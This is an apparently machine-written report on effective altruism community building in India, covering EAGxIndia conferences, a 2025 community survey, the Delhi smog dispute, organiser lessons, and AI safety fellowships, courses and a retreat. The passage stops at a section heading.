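# Effective altruism community building and AI safety talent in India

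## The Indian community and its 2025 survey

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good. Its members usually group the world's problems into "cause areas". The ones that come up repeatedly at Indian events are global health and development, animal welfare, and large-scale catastrophic risks such as pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety, which belongs to the last group, is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some people in the field study how to make AI systems behave as intended, while others work on AI governance, which covers laws, standards and oversight.

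The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the international organisation that supports EA groups and conferences. It runs the EA Global conferences itself. Regional conferences are called EAGx, on the model of TED and TEDx. According to *EAGxIndia 2025* (2025), the official page of that year's Indian conference, CEA provides money and support, while local organisers choose the content, process admissions and produce the event.

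Organisers in India often talk about careers with a pipeline in mind, meaning the steps that take a person from first interest in a field to paid work in it. In AI safety, the steps might be an introductory course, a mentored project, a fellowship, and then a grant or a job. People leave at every step, so high attendance at an introductory talk is weak evidence of how many will end up in the field. A career transition is a move from another job or course of study into work on a cause that EA prioritises. It is harder to establish a programme's counterfactual effect, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the programme.

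### Who organises what

EA India is a national network of people and groups with no single organisation in charge. Organisers estimate that it includes about 25 active organisations across all cause areas. One of the longer-running ones is the Indian Network for Impact (INI). Since 2021, it has run events, workshops, competitions and fellowships, and connected students and professionals with organisations abroad, according to its *About Us* page. INI also keeps a Slack workspace for people in India who engage with EA, and screens newcomers with a short form. Its team ran the 2023 and 2025 EAGx conferences, according to its 2026 post *What 300 conversations taught us about community building*.

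India also has city and university groups below the national level. Effective Altruism Kolkata receives help from CEA's Organiser Support Program. Students at the National Institute of Technology in Agartala run EA NITA, also with CEA's support. EA IIIT Delhi, at a technical university, credits its founder, Prabhat Soni, with organising the first EA fellowship in India. Soni also co-organised EA India and worked on its early strategy.

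EAGxIndia is the closest thing the whole network has to a shared meeting. The dates and aims below come from the official pages *EAGxIndia 2023*, *EAGxIndia 2024* (2024), the 2025 page already mentioned, and *EAGxIndia 2026* (2026).

| Dates | City and venue | What the organisers emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 January 2023 | Jaipur, Le Méridien | A foundation for EA ideas in a young community |
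| 19–20 October 2024 | Bangalore, Conrad | Introducing EA to a broad Indian audience; faster growth of local groups |
| 13–14 December 2025 | New Delhi, India International Centre | Projects in search of founders, ways to build skills, sources of funding |
| 19–20 September 2026 | New Delhi, Aloft Aerocity | Careers and projects from South Asia; a fair of organisations, funders and fellowships |

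Over the four editions, the emphasis shifts from explaining EA to finding people something to do, but the planned size hardly changes. Organisers hoped for nearly 300 people in Jaipur and 300 in New Delhi in 2025, and a machine-written listing on CEA's *Opportunities Board* advertised the 2026 conference for up to 250.

The EAGxIndia conference in Jaipur drew 163 attendees. *Celebrating EAGxLatAm and EAGxIndia*, CEA's account of the event, reports that about 70% of them came from within India. Attendees made an average of 12.36 new connections, the highest figure CEA had recorded at any of its conferences, and rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 8.77 out of 10. The programme already included AI safety. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI spoke about research agendas, and Michael Aird of the think tank Rethink Priorities took questions on AI governance. One attendee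 wrote afterwards that Aird's session had led to new career options in AI policy.

*Join us at EAGxIndia 2024 in Bengaluru, on 19–20 October, 2024!* (Malone, Lingala and colleagues, 2024), which announced the second conference, went further and mentioned "multiple reports" of people moving into new careers as a direct result of the first, but gave no number. A person's own report is also weak evidence of a counterfactual effect, since somebody who travels to Jaipur for a weekend on high-impact careers might well have changed careers anyway.

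### What 60 people answered

Before the December 2025 conference, its organising team asked the Indian community what it wanted, using a Google form that took about four minutes. The team shared the form on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), Slack and WhatsApp, by email and in a newsletter, and people could answer anonymously. It received sixty responses. The team removed one or two clear duplicates but could not rule out others. Many people skipped questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

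Of the survey's respondents, 58.3% wanted the conference to cover AI safety and governance (35 people if all 60 answered), more than chose any other topic. Global health and development came close behind, as did career planning. The formats respondents most wanted were one-to-one meetings and time to network, and the conference app later logged more than a thousand one-to-ones.

The answers about barriers and wishes matter more for the pipeline:

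| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier: lack of India-relevant jobs and fellowships | 30 of 55 | 54.5% |
| Barrier: unsure where to find information about EA and EA India | 27 of 55 | 49.1% |
| Wanted after the conference: regional retreats or fellowships | 36 of 59 | 61.0% |
| Wanted after the conference: India-focused funding circles or project incubators | 33 of 59 | 55.9% |

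A further 47.3% chose the lack of funding circles as a barrier. (A funding circle is a group of donors who look at proposals together; an incubator helps founders through the first months of a project.)

Most of the 58 respondents were not new to EA, and 24 called themselves heavily involved, meaning that they had worked or volunteered in it, belonged to a group, or read and posted on the Forum. Yet only about 30% had engaged with EA India's events or discussions more than once or twice in the previous three months, and more than half, including some of the heavily involved, rated their connection to the Indian community at 2 or 3 out of 5. People can evidently be active in EA globally or in one city without feeling much connection to the national community. Respondents gave higher ratings when asked whether EA India supported their goals. This surprised the organisers, who guessed that most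 of the value was coming from a few well-connected individuals.

With only 60 answers, the survey gives rough estimates of the community's views. For example, 30 of 55 respondents pointed to missing jobs and fellowships. If those 55 were a random sample from a much larger community, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.545 × 0.455 ÷ 55), or about 13 percentage points. The true share could then be anywhere from roughly 41% to 68%, so we can't safely say that most of the community sees jobs as a barrier. We also can't rank the barriers reliably, because only three more people cited missing jobs than missing information, and only one more cited missing information than funding.

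The sample was not random, because respondents selected themselves from people EA's own channels already reached, and no formula can correct for that. The survey missed people who had never found the Slack workspace, so the 49% who did not know where to look may understate the problem. The measured demand for AI safety sessions could be too high or too low, depending on who chose to fill in a form about a conference programme. INI's organisers say that very few people in India complete their surveys, even after five or ten reminders, which suggests that the 60 respondents were unusually willing to answer.

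The organisers also concluded that interest in high-impact careers "is not translating into observable career transitions", but none of their published questions counted transitions or asked who had applied for what. They describe the barriers question once as being about moving into high-impact work and once as being about engaging with the EA community at all. The same answer to it would cover both a student who finds few Indian fellowships to apply for and a professional who has been turned down for several.

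A few dozen engaged people, asked separately, named the same gaps, which is fairly modest but still useful evidence. A Kolkata organiser had also complained about scattered information in September 2024, writing in *Insights from a community builder in India* that it was hard to know whom to contact without an official EA India website and that one established member had not replied.

### What organisers started afterwards

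Organisers first closed the information gap, which was the easiest to close. EA India now has a website and, since January 2026, a monthly newsletter. By spring 2026 the WhatsApp community had about 360 members, six times the number who had answered the survey. Organisers also began a series of career talks, with one on AI safety in February and one on animal welfare in March. They started online gatherings for single cause areas as well, the first on AI safety.

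A mentorship programme opened in January, and organisers matched five of the fifteen applicants with mentors. Fifteen applications are too few to say much about demand, but the ratio is consistent with a community where more people want guidance than are able to give it. Organisers scheduled a second round for April and started training volunteers who wanted to test their fit for a career change.

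For April to June they planned online co-working, meetups in five cities (Delhi, Mumbai, Bangalore, Hyderabad and Chennai) and help with fundraising for new projects. The fundraising help is the closest of these to the funding circles that 33 people had asked for, but it teaches participants to write grant applications, find funders and comply with Indian law rather than giving them money. In May, EA India Talks held *EA India Virtual*, a free online event over two evenings with AI safety as one of four themes. Its hosts invited MATS and Apart Research, two organisations that train newcomers to AI safety research, and listed a talk on getting from India to "AISI", an abbreviation that government AI safety institutes use.

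Most of this consists of channels and events. These address the complaint about information well but do very little about the complaint about jobs. That is not much of a criticism of volunteers, since creating a job costs far more than running a newsletter. Some people in the community worry about its habit of holding events. *Field Notes from India #1*, a 2026 EA Forum post, describes India's community as a village despite the country's size and asks whether organisers are "planning more meetups for the same people". It suggests judging a proposed event by what will carry the work forward afterwards, which a membership count doesn't measure. The survey's organisers wrote that meeting a community's needs will probably improve its members' experience, but they were less sure that it is a good use of donors' money.

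### The dispute over Delhi's air

The 2025 conference also set off an argument about how decisions get made in a network with nobody formally in charge. On 15 November, four weeks before the event, Nishit (2025) published *EAGxIndia 2025*, an EA Forum post subtitled "A Call for Safety/Caution", which objected to holding the conference in New Delhi in December. Five other community members co-signed it. Nishit is listed among those who announced the 2024 edition.

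India's Air Quality Index (AQI) runs from 0 to 500, and the Central Pollution Control Board calls anything above 400 "severe". Nishit cited readings of 428, 418 and 404 for 11, 12 and 13 November, and levels of PM2.5 (fine particles that reach deep into the lungs) up to 30 times the World Health Organization's recommended limit. The smog returns every winter, so the organisers could have foreseen it. Nishit thought it was too late for large changes and so did not ask them to cancel. Nishit's main complaint was that people deciding whether to apply, especially from abroad, could not learn of the risk from the official page. The page did include a COVID answer that recommended outdoor space or good ventilation, which is the wrong advice in severe smog. The same boilerplate answer appears on CEA's pages for the other Indian conferences.

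Another commenter quoted a warning email to registered attendees, in which the organisers promised N95 masks, advised taking the metro instead of motorbikes or auto-rickshaws, and suggested that anyone at serious risk might do best to stay away. Nishit replied that a warning after registration comes too late, and that Delhi taxis generally have no air filters either.

Dion, the CEA coordinator in charge of the event, replied on 17 November and took responsibility as one of the main decision-makers. Dion wrote that attendance data from Jaipur and Bangalore showed that a large majority of attendees came from the Delhi area. Because of the team's other commitments, the next possible date was March 2026, which would have left 2025 without a conference, and local members had a "significantly stronger preference" for Delhi that year over waiting. The organisers would keep sessions indoors in air-conditioned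 rooms, bring in extra air purifiers, hand out free N95 masks and tell attendees about the risk beforehand. Dion acknowledged that these steps would reduce the risk but not remove it, and that the website and speaker invitations should have mentioned the risk.

A commenter called particlemania, who spends part of each year in Delhi, argued that where people live doesn't show where they want to meet. The capital region is large, its traffic is slow, and the venue was in an expensive central district, so many residents would commute across the city at the hours when the air is worst. Particlemania would have preferred to take one domestic flight and stay near a venue elsewhere, and knew several active members who had long opposed a winter conference in Delhi. Another commenter, Maria Evans, asked how many people the team had consulted and what those people had said.

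The rejoinder seems right on the narrow point. Dion's account of local opinion compares Delhi in December with waiting until March, so it does not show that people preferred Delhi to Bangalore or Jaipur in the same month, which was the choice the critics cared about. The attendance claim is also hard to reconcile with CEA's figures. Only about 70% of the Jaipur attendees came from India, so a majority could have come from Delhi only if about seven in ten of the Indian attendees lived there. Perhaps Dion meant a majority of the Indian attendees. The community survey could have tested local preferences, but none of its published questions were about city or month, and the invitation to take it already gave December as the date.

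One participant in the thread expected that holding the event in Delhi would bring more policy people and useful contacts for AI governance ahead of the government's AI summit there in February 2026. But the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who had not planned to attend, wrote that the post would probably have been enough to make him cancel if he had. Losing visitors like him hurts a community that is short of mentors.

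The air pollution during the conference supported the critics. On the first day Delhi's AQI was 431 at 4 pm and 446 two hours later, and the authorities brought in their strictest emergency measures, as News On AIR's *Delhi-NCR Air Quality Worsens, Stage IV GRAP Activated* (2025) reported. On the second day the index reached 461, the highest of the winter to that point and the second-highest for any December day since the monitoring system began in 2015, according to The Week's *Delhi AQI at 461 sets record for second-worst December day* (2025). These are outdoor readings, and attendees' exposure depended on the purifiers, their masks and how far they had to travel.

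In the November exchange, Dion had already promised the critics earlier dates for 2026 and a look at other cities. Organisers set the next EAGxIndia for 19–20 September, before the smog season, but kept it in New Delhi, this time at a hotel in the district beside the airport.

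## National strategy and outreach to students and professionals

India's EA community has no central body that could adopt a national strategy. The closest thing to a strategy is a long list of lessons from the organisers of the Indian Network for Impact (INI). The list came out in spring 2026 or a little later, since EAGx India's *Inside EA India*, which reports the results of the community survey, describes it as the survey team's next post.

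INI's organisers base their lessons on a year of full-time organising (February 2022 to January 2023), two EAGx conferences, and more than 300 one-to-one conversations, mostly with people aged 18 to 35 in the early or middle part of their careers. They call the lessons personal observations from one country and say that some may be wrong. They published no tally of what people told them, so readers can't tell how many conversations support a given lesson.

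### What INI recommends

Organisers in large countries tend to argue about centralisation, but INI's team thinks these arguments are rarely useful. They would let different groups make their own decisions about events and projects, while everyone shares information on one well-moderated platform. They warn against letting a few people hold control while information is scattered. The dispute over Delhi's smog looks like a mild case of this, since a small team made the decision and the official page left out the risk.

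INI advises people to choose what to work on by starting from whatever their region has in surplus. The United States has spare capital, so it makes sense for it to have many grant-makers. In India, the organisers see a "perceived" surplus of technical talent, though they give no figures. They also write that Indians miss real opportunities because they lack research training. Both can be true if India has many good programmers but few people with practice in choosing a research question, testing it and writing it up. In that case, the surplus is less useful to AI safety research than it first sounds.

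Something usually stops people from using a surplus, and INI's organisers describe funders, individuals and organisations waiting for one another. Funders want to see people who excite them already doing visibly important work. Individuals want openings that use their skills and will pay reasonably well within a year or two. Organisations could create those openings, but they need funders' money to hire. When any of the three is scarce, people start keeping funders' contact details to themselves, poaching each other's staff and not passing on job openings. INI's team compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all shared. They think a community builder should make sharing worthwhile again, and that this requires staying out of factions, even if that means losing some friendships.

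To find the particular obstacle, they suggest talking separately to five people from each of the three groups, preferably people who disagree. The organiser then posts every point they raised, runs a poll, and holds more one-to-ones with those who voted. The aim is to find an important problem that is "nobody's job yet". This is cheap and probably gets better answers than another survey, but organisers will pick people they already know, who can't report what keeps strangers away.

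In INI's experience, newcomers hold back because they feel like impostors or can't see what difference they would make. A credible senior person can help with both by trusting them early with a small project that gives quick feedback, perhaps a serious volunteer role. After a few of these, they can take on work with much slower feedback, which INI's organisers believe produces most of the value. Such senior people are scarce, and EA India's mentorship programme already has too few of them.

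Recruiting those senior people is a separate problem. According to *Field Notes from India #1*, well-known Indian engineers, founders and policymakers already see each other several times a month at closed events and on committees, so one more introduction is worth almost nothing to them. Yet somebody in the community has proposed a new gathering nearly every week since the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, and few of the proposals explain why such people would come.

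Early-career people are in the opposite position. INI's organisers estimate that somebody trying to pair up collaborators must talk to about 150 people before good co-founder matches start to appear, because a match needs seven things at once: competence, personal chemistry, complementary skills, a similar stage of life, shared context, concern for the same problem and the right timing. The figure is plausible. If each condition held half the time, independently, all seven would hold once in 2⁷ = 128 cases. But one match per 150 conversations would mean only about two matches from INI's 300 conversations, which is very little data for a rule. The organisers recommend events as the fastest way to meet that many people. Attendees at the Jaipur conference made about 12 new connections each, so an ordinary participant would need about a dozen conferences to meet 150 people. The rule is therefore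 more useful to an organiser who talks to everybody.

They also estimate that a community should have about 70 experienced members for every 30 new ones, to keep its standards of reasoning high while admitting newcomers. At that ratio, an event for 250 people would have room for 75 newcomers, but India may struggle to supply the 175 experienced members. Most of the survey's respondents did not call themselves heavily involved, and 25 of 58 had never attended an EAGxIndia.

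### Why people leave

INI's team thinks that people often drop out while they still care about the work. They go months without visible progress or outside recognition, and in India they have fewer peers doing similar work and fewer organisations to compare themselves with. The cost of turning down a conventional job also keeps growing. Many people in this age group expect to support retired parents or younger siblings, and they watch former classmates' salaries rise while they miss their own financial targets.

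Conventional careers also have a strong pull in India because people who leave the standard path may find it hard to return. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who comes from Kerala and had lived in the San Francisco Bay Area for three years, wrote on the EA Forum in about 2022 that getting a stable job in India depends on paper credentials. Kerala's state transport department required its bus drivers to have at least a high-school degree, and people with PhDs queued for a few government clerk posts.

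INI's organisers conclude that recruiters should tell people how uncertain the career is before they commit. They accept that many will then drop out. They think it is harmful for a recruit to discover halfway that the path is less certain than the recruiter implied, because the lost trust is hard to win back. They compare the warning's effect to that of an insurance deductible, the part of a claim that customers pay themselves. Customers who accept a large deductible probably don't expect to claim much, just as recruits who stay after hearing the odds are probably willing to accept them.

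The frankness seems right, but the insurance analogy also suggests a problem, since people accept large deductibles partly because they can afford them. If parents' retirement is a main reason for leaving, honest warnings will select for family money as well as commitment. INI's advice to have enough savings or funding to live on for two years before trying anything unconventional would do the same. The two years are again an estimate, in this case of the minimum time it takes to do something "mildly successful", though INI's own full-time stretch lasted one year.

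### The cost of a career transition

INI's organisers want anyone who spends donors' money on community building to compare the results with an alternative. In their hypothetical example, an event for 250 people costs $100,000 and helps 10 of them (4%) make a career transition. The event costs $400 per attendee and $10,000 per transition, so a programme that spends less than $10,000 per transition would do better.

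The figures are hypothetical, and INI does not give them as the cost or result of any Indian conference. They also leave out the counterfactual. Some of the ten would have changed careers anyway, so the better measure is

cost per additional transition = budget ÷ (transitions × share that would not otherwise have happened).

If half of the ten people would have moved without the event, the cost per additional move is $100,000 ÷ (10 × 0.5) = $20,000. If nine of the ten would have, it is $100,000. Nobody has measured this share for India, so organisers have to guess it, and the result depends mostly on their guess.

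Small counts add uncertainty. If an organiser observes ten transitions, and transitions are rare and independent, the 95% confidence interval for the event's underlying average is about 5 to 18. The cost per transition could then be anywhere from roughly $5,400 to $21,000, without accounting for people who would have made the transition anyway. An organiser can't use this measure from a single conference to tell a good programme from a mediocre one.

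Still, the benchmark is useful as a rough check on small projects. A mentorship round that cost $2,000 and produced one transition would comfortably beat it, even if there was a 50% chance that the person would have moved anyway. The comparison makes volunteer projects look more cost-effective than they are, because their budgets leave out volunteers' time. It also treats all transitions as equal, though one person who founds a good organisation may matter more than nine others combined. INI's organisers suggest counting such exceptional people separately if the aim is to find them, and they asked readers to propose better measures.

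One reader asked them instead for examples of material changes that the EA India community had made in the previous five years. Someone from Impactful Giving, an Indian organisation that advises wealthy donors, seconded the question and asked whether community building had made a counterfactual contribution to any such change. Impactful Giving does not appear to have been hostile to INI, which had thanked one of its members for feedback on the draft. Neither question seems to have received a reply.

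The missing answer doesn't prove that nothing changed, since a small team may not have got round to answering. But INI's organisers call transparency foundational, and say that if they started again they would do more to help outsiders understand their work. A list of ten people who had changed careers, with each person's guess at what they would have done otherwise, would be weak evidence by most standards, but much better than what is now available.

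### An organiser's account from Kolkata

INI's advice mostly concerns people who have already heard of EA. Nayanika, an organiser who had spent a year building a group in Kolkata, wrote in *Insights from a community builder in India* (2024) that most students there had "zero clue" what EA was and were not curious to find out. One volunteer reported that a college club would not approve an introductory talk because "EA is almost dead in India". College authorities were mostly conservative and hard to persuade. Professionals were hard to reach too, because working hours in India are longer than in many other countries.

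These are one person's observations in one city, but they show a difficulty with the 70:30 rule, which would allow very few new members in a city with hardly any experienced ones. Nayanika wanted to get people to come first, using some "incentive" or "point of attraction", and then show them what EA could offer. Nayanika had not settled on an incentive and asked readers of the post for ideas, noting that there was no funding yet.

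When a commenter asked whether Indians whose incomes had recently risen were interested in giving, Nayanika said that the Kolkata group prioritized careers over donations because incomes in India are so uneven. Better careers might enable people to donate later.

Nayanika was most hopeful about the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), through which CEA helped students start EA groups. The post calls it a "brilliant opportunity" for India that remained untapped because students who have never heard of EA do not apply to start an EA group. Nayanika also proposed a training programme for city organisers, open to every promising city. Nayanika hoped to use such support to reach the many technology and policy workers in West Bengal, the state around Kolkata.

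The proposal was partly a response to how CEA chose where to pay organisers. Nayanika quoted a plan to add paid capacity in cities with many highly engaged members per organiser, and objected that people need something to engage with before they can become highly engaged. The reasoning is sound, because a funder who waits for engaged members will keep funding the cities that already have them. But the quoted plan is weak evidence of CEA's policy in 2024. It comes from *CEA's Plans for 2021* (MaxDalton, 2020), a set of draft plans that CEA did not intend as commitments, and is one item under support for "hub cities". The same document lists research into how much CEA should focus on promising emerging markets.

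EA India now has the website that Nayanika asked for, and CEA has gone some way towards meeting two other requests:

- **Training for city organisers.** Benzo (2025), in *One of the Highest-Impact Things You Can Do As A Student*, invited city and national organisers to join CEA's Organiser Support Programme. CEA's *City and National Organiser Support Programme* offers at least three meetings with an experienced mentor, help with planning a season and, for new groups, training to run a first introductory course. Effective Altruism Kolkata has joined, and in late 2025 Nayanika was considering a mentor's suggestion to host an EA Summit in the city.
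- **Money for basic expenses.** In August 2025 CEA invited EA groups of any type or size to apply, in *Apply now: Group Support Grants are back*. The grants mostly pay for snacks, books and rooms. A few countries are excluded, but India is not among them.

Money to pay an organiser is harder to get. CEA pays organisers through its Community Building Grants programme, but on the *Community Building Grants* page it invites only existing recipients to apply for renewal. In *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, Naomi N (2026) confirmed that the programme would stay closed to new applicants and named eleven recipients for the year. Ten are EA groups in Europe, Israel, Australia and the United States. The eleventh is AI Safety India, so the programme funds community building in India only for AI safety. A Kolkata organiser who wanted a salary would have to apply to the EA Infrastructure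 Fund instead.

CEA explains that organisers can repeat the standard EAGx conference model anywhere, whereas the best city groups all work differently and depend heavily on their leaders. Naomi N admits that ending the programme's mentoring and retreats may make it harder to recruit and keep good community builders. In India, CEA's preference for repeatable models favours an annual conference over full-time staff in a city like Kolkata, although INI found that people mainly wanted mentorship, career guidance and long-term roles.

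Nayanika's post also quotes Gopalakrishnan, whose criticism goes beyond funding. After two years organising volunteers around a school for about 270 mostly underprivileged children in Kharagpur, also in West Bengal, Gopalakrishnan saw EA as a movement led from wealthy countries and "incoherent with the lived realities of the developing world". Gopalakrishnan thought it took "massive privilege" to sit in London or the Bay Area and worry about existential risk, and found it bizarre that the movement had come to consider paying engineers to stop building artificial general intelligence.

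Gopalakrishnan wrongly accuses EA of ignoring diminishing returns, asking how many mosquito nets one can donate before something else saves more lives. EA researchers commonly try to answer that question by asking what the next dollar would achieve. The complaint that outsiders' calculations leave out social and cultural detail is harder to dismiss, and, as Nayanika also argues, more Indian researchers and leaders would help address it. Concern about AI risk could be justified even if mainly rich people have time for it, since a global catastrophe would also harm poor countries. The criticism still matters for recruitment, as a student who agrees with it may not return after a first meeting. The community survey can't show how common that view is because it reached few people outside the movement.

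### Groups at universities

Two months after Nayanika's post, CEA's *Launch and grow your university group* announced that students founding a group could apply directly to the Organiser Support Programme, which had absorbed UGAP. The programme lasts three weeks, and organisers may receive mentoring for the rest of the semester. It paid them no stipend at the time of the announcement. Students who want to start an AI safety group now go to Kairos, a separate organisation.

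By November 2025, a single round of the combined programme included 119 groups from 45 countries. CEA reported that several organisers said they would not have run their groups without it. This is relevant evidence of the programme's effect, but the organisers were giving feedback to a programme that had just helped them, which may have biased their answers. The programme also does not address Nayanika's original problem, that students who have never heard of EA don't apply.

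Student organisers at IIIT Delhi have found something close to the incentive Nayanika was looking for. EA IIITD's *Get Involved* page describes an eight-week introductory programme in which four or five students and a facilitator meet for an hour a week, after an hour or two of reading or videos. Participants get free books and, depending on the semester and their year, can take the programme as a "Self-Growth" course through PhiloSoc, the institute's philosophy club. The page lists the course as worth "1/2 credits", which could mean one or two credits, or half a credit.

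Academic credit costs donors nothing and lets a student with a full timetable count 16 to 24 hours of EA as coursework, though it may also attract people who mainly want the credit. Other groups could find the arrangement hard to copy. EA IIITD's *People* page lists three student organisers, all of whom also held posts in PhiloSoc. The Kolkata volunteer whose college club refused even a talk had no such position. The arrangement also depends on finding successors, since the three organisers were in their third or fourth year when they wrote their profiles.

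EA NITA, the group at NIT Agartala, runs a similar course but does not advertise any credit for it. Its *Registration Form* for the "even" semester of 2026 lists eight weekly 90-minute discussions with readings beforehand, plus social events and one-to-one advice. The group also promises help afterwards with starting a project or joining an organisation.

Neither group has published how many students finished its course or what they did next. Even a successful course of this size would take years to show results. If 4% of participants eventually changed careers, as in INI's illustration, a group with four or five students per cohort would need five or six cohorts to produce one career change, and that student would still have to finish a degree.

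## Courses, fellowships and gatherings for AI safety

An introductory EA course may persuade a student to work on AI safety, but it doesn't teach them how. Since 2024, organisers have offered more specialised training in India through fellowships, online courses, a retreat and hackathons. They usually announced these in detail but published little or nothing about the results.

### Fellowships from Axiom Futures and Impact Academy

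Impact Academy runs fellowships that prepare people for careers in AI safety. It incubated Axiom Futures to find technical talent in India. In June 2024, Axiom launched the Summer Pilot Fellowship, its first programme for aspiring researchers in alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The fellowship was open to advanced university students and working professionals, who would spend two months full-time on a research project with mentors from AI safety labs and institutions. Axiom offered them a stipend, housing and office space in Bangalore, and a funded week in London.

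For two months, fellows did not face the financial pressure that INI's organisers blame for many departures. Axiom's research manager, Taufeeque, had already made the move it was recommending. Taufeeque had graduated in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay in 2022 and was an alignment research engineer at FAR AI. Axiom does not appear to have published how many fellows it had, what research they produced or where they went next. It housed them in Bangalore, so there were probably few enough to follow up by email.

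Axiom's online AI Safety Careers Course was meant for a much wider group: students, young professionals and even interested high-school pupils, from law, economics and public policy as well as the sciences (Axiom Futures, 2024). It was mainly for Indians at home and abroad, though anyone could apply. Participants would study one module a week for eight to ten weeks and discuss it with their cohort in a seminar, and Axiom expected some of them to also do a project. The announcement lists no fee. Axiom does not appear to have published completion figures for this course either.

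The course ran between June and August 2024, at the same time as the fellowship, so nobody could finish one and then apply for the other that summer. Graduates could have then applied to Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship, which took applications until the end of 2024. They would have faced much stiffer competition there, because it sought "exceptional" science and engineering talent worldwide.

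Impact Academy (2024) offered a fellowship with full-time, in-person placements of three to six months. Its partners included the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, the company Conjecture and the UK government's AI safety institute. The fellowship covered salary, living expenses and research costs, and included mentoring and individual coaching. Fellows whose visas were delayed could start work from a shared office in one of the field's hubs.

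Impact Academy promised $2,000 to anyone who referred a candidate it went on to place, and was recruiting advisers to look for more candidates. It evidently did not expect enough suitable people to apply unprompted, even if India has a surplus of technical talent. Near the top of its announcement, Impact Academy wrote that there "may be opportunities" to stay on after a placement, but further down it wrote that fellows who did well would have "reliable opportunities" to do so. It does not appear to have published any placement results, including how many fellows stayed on.

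### AI Safety India's free course

Aditya Raj, who founded the EA group at NIT Agartala, later started AI Safety India and announced a free online course for the summer of 2025. The course was for students, engineers and early-career researchers with no background in AI safety. According to AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, participants would meet in groups of five to ten and put in six to ten hours a week, with eight weeks of study followed by a two-week project. The post listed motivation, thoughtfulness and readiness to contribute as the criteria for admission.

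Raj's team thought existing introductory courses taught theory without practice, so it planned coding exercises for every week. The course was to be the first of three phases. In the second, the best participants would join an in-person research fellowship in India, and in the third they would write and submit papers.

The team sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, and hoped to reach at least 100 participants. The table compares its three budgets with a benchmark of $10,000 per career transition, implied by the hypothetical example in *What 300 conversations taught us about community building in India*.

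| Budget | Of which pay | Cost per participant, if 100 take part | Transitions needed to beat the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,710 (minimum) | None | $67 | 1 |
| $34,210 (expected) | $25,000 | $342 | 4 |
| $61,710 (ambitious) | $50,000 | $617 | 7 |

These are low thresholds for a course with 100 participants, before subtracting the people who would have changed careers anyway, but the Manifund page for AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI* shows $0 raised. The lack of money need not have stopped the course, since the team said it could manage on the minimum budget with volunteers. Even that budget included subscriptions to two video-call services and $2,000 for automatic transcription. Volunteers' time was probably scarcer than money, since the team described itself as already "sort of Overloaded".

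AI Safety India does not appear to have published how many people enrolled or finished. Raj's next EA Forum post, a year after the announcement, was on a different subject.

### A week in Ooty

In June 2025, fifteen people spent a week in Ooty, a hill town in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, discussing AI alignment and building things with AI tools. The two organisers had never run an event for more than about ten people. They received 25 applications, and each interviewed the applicants separately by video call to reduce bias. Participants contributed about $35 each, or about $525 in total, and got three meals a day. The organisers did not say what the venue cost or who paid for it.

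One aim was to start a community to work against "gradual disempowerment", the possibility that people lose their influence over the economy, politics and culture bit by bit as AI takes over more of the work, without any single system seizing power. Participants found this more worrying than a sudden takeover. They argued that small cultures were already losing their customs to the internet, English and fast food. If supply chains come to serve the industries that keep AI running, people will have less economic bargaining power and therefore less political power. Algorithms that compete for their attention would also make it harder for them to organise.

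Participants disagreed about how fast AI would progress. One expected an intelligence explosion soon after AI systems could do research, because many copies could work in parallel, share what they learned and improve themselves. Another replied that growth in nature levels off, so progress would continue only if researchers kept finding new methods. This participant added that even a server full of Einsteins might fall far short of superintelligence.

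The sessions where participants made something went best. Some people talked for too long without noticing, so the group tried several AI coding tools and built a usable timer app for its discussions. Three people built a game in which an AI game master simulates how officials and others respond to misinformation during an election. Another participant demonstrated an app that drew a live map of the group's conversations, including tangents. The organisers thought a hands-on demonstration of connecting AI models to other software did more than any other session to make powerful AI feel real, though some participants found it too technical.

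The organisers also singled out a forecasting workshop. Participants gave probabilities for various claims, revised them as new evidence came in, and discussed them until their views converged. The workshop used Brier scores to judge the forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The method penalises misplaced confidence, which makes it a good exercise for a group that argues about the future of AI.

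The organisers wrote that in a separate session on prediction markets, the group "saw the IMO gold coming", meaning it expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did the following month. They did not publish the probabilities or scores, so it is hard to know how much credit the group deserves.

The organisers selected people for enthusiasm, fit and shared expectations, and set no technical prerequisites. By their own account, this meant that experienced participants sat through repeated explanations of the basics, while newcomers could not follow the more advanced discussions. Some felt "thrown into the deep end". The organisers, who had been reading about AI risk for years, concluded that beginners needed a gentler start, more suggestions for what they could do, and less detail about how badly things might go. For next time, they considered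 either setting prerequisites or running parallel tracks with a buddy system.

Scheduling was another weakness. Sessions ran over, breaks were lost, and the group spent a lot of time discussing how to run its discussions. The organisers had left gaps in the timetable for flexibility, but the preceding sessions mostly ran into them. They had to drop at least seven planned sessions, including one on practical preparation for the next five years, which might have given newcomers some of the guidance they lacked. Most people slept through the morning yoga, and some participants wanted at least a month's notice of the dates.

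The organisers also found that they could not both run the retreat and take part in it, and they listed burnout among the problems. They attributed most of the problems to underestimating the operational work. *Field Notes from India #1* also calls operational excellence the bottleneck for Indian community events in general, and criticises people for treating it as lower in status than ideas.

In a mid-week survey, participants called the retreat very useful compared with what they would otherwise have been doing. The organisers gave no numbers, and people who have set aside a week for a retreat tend to rate it generously. Several projects continued afterwards, but the organisers did not report whether anyone had applied for a fellowship or changed jobs. They planned smaller events in Bangalore to test fixes, and a better retreat the following year. Still, the post-mortem is more useful to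 the next organiser than anything Axiom Futures or Impact Academy seems to have published about its own much more expensive programmes.

### The AI Impact Summit and the safety mixer

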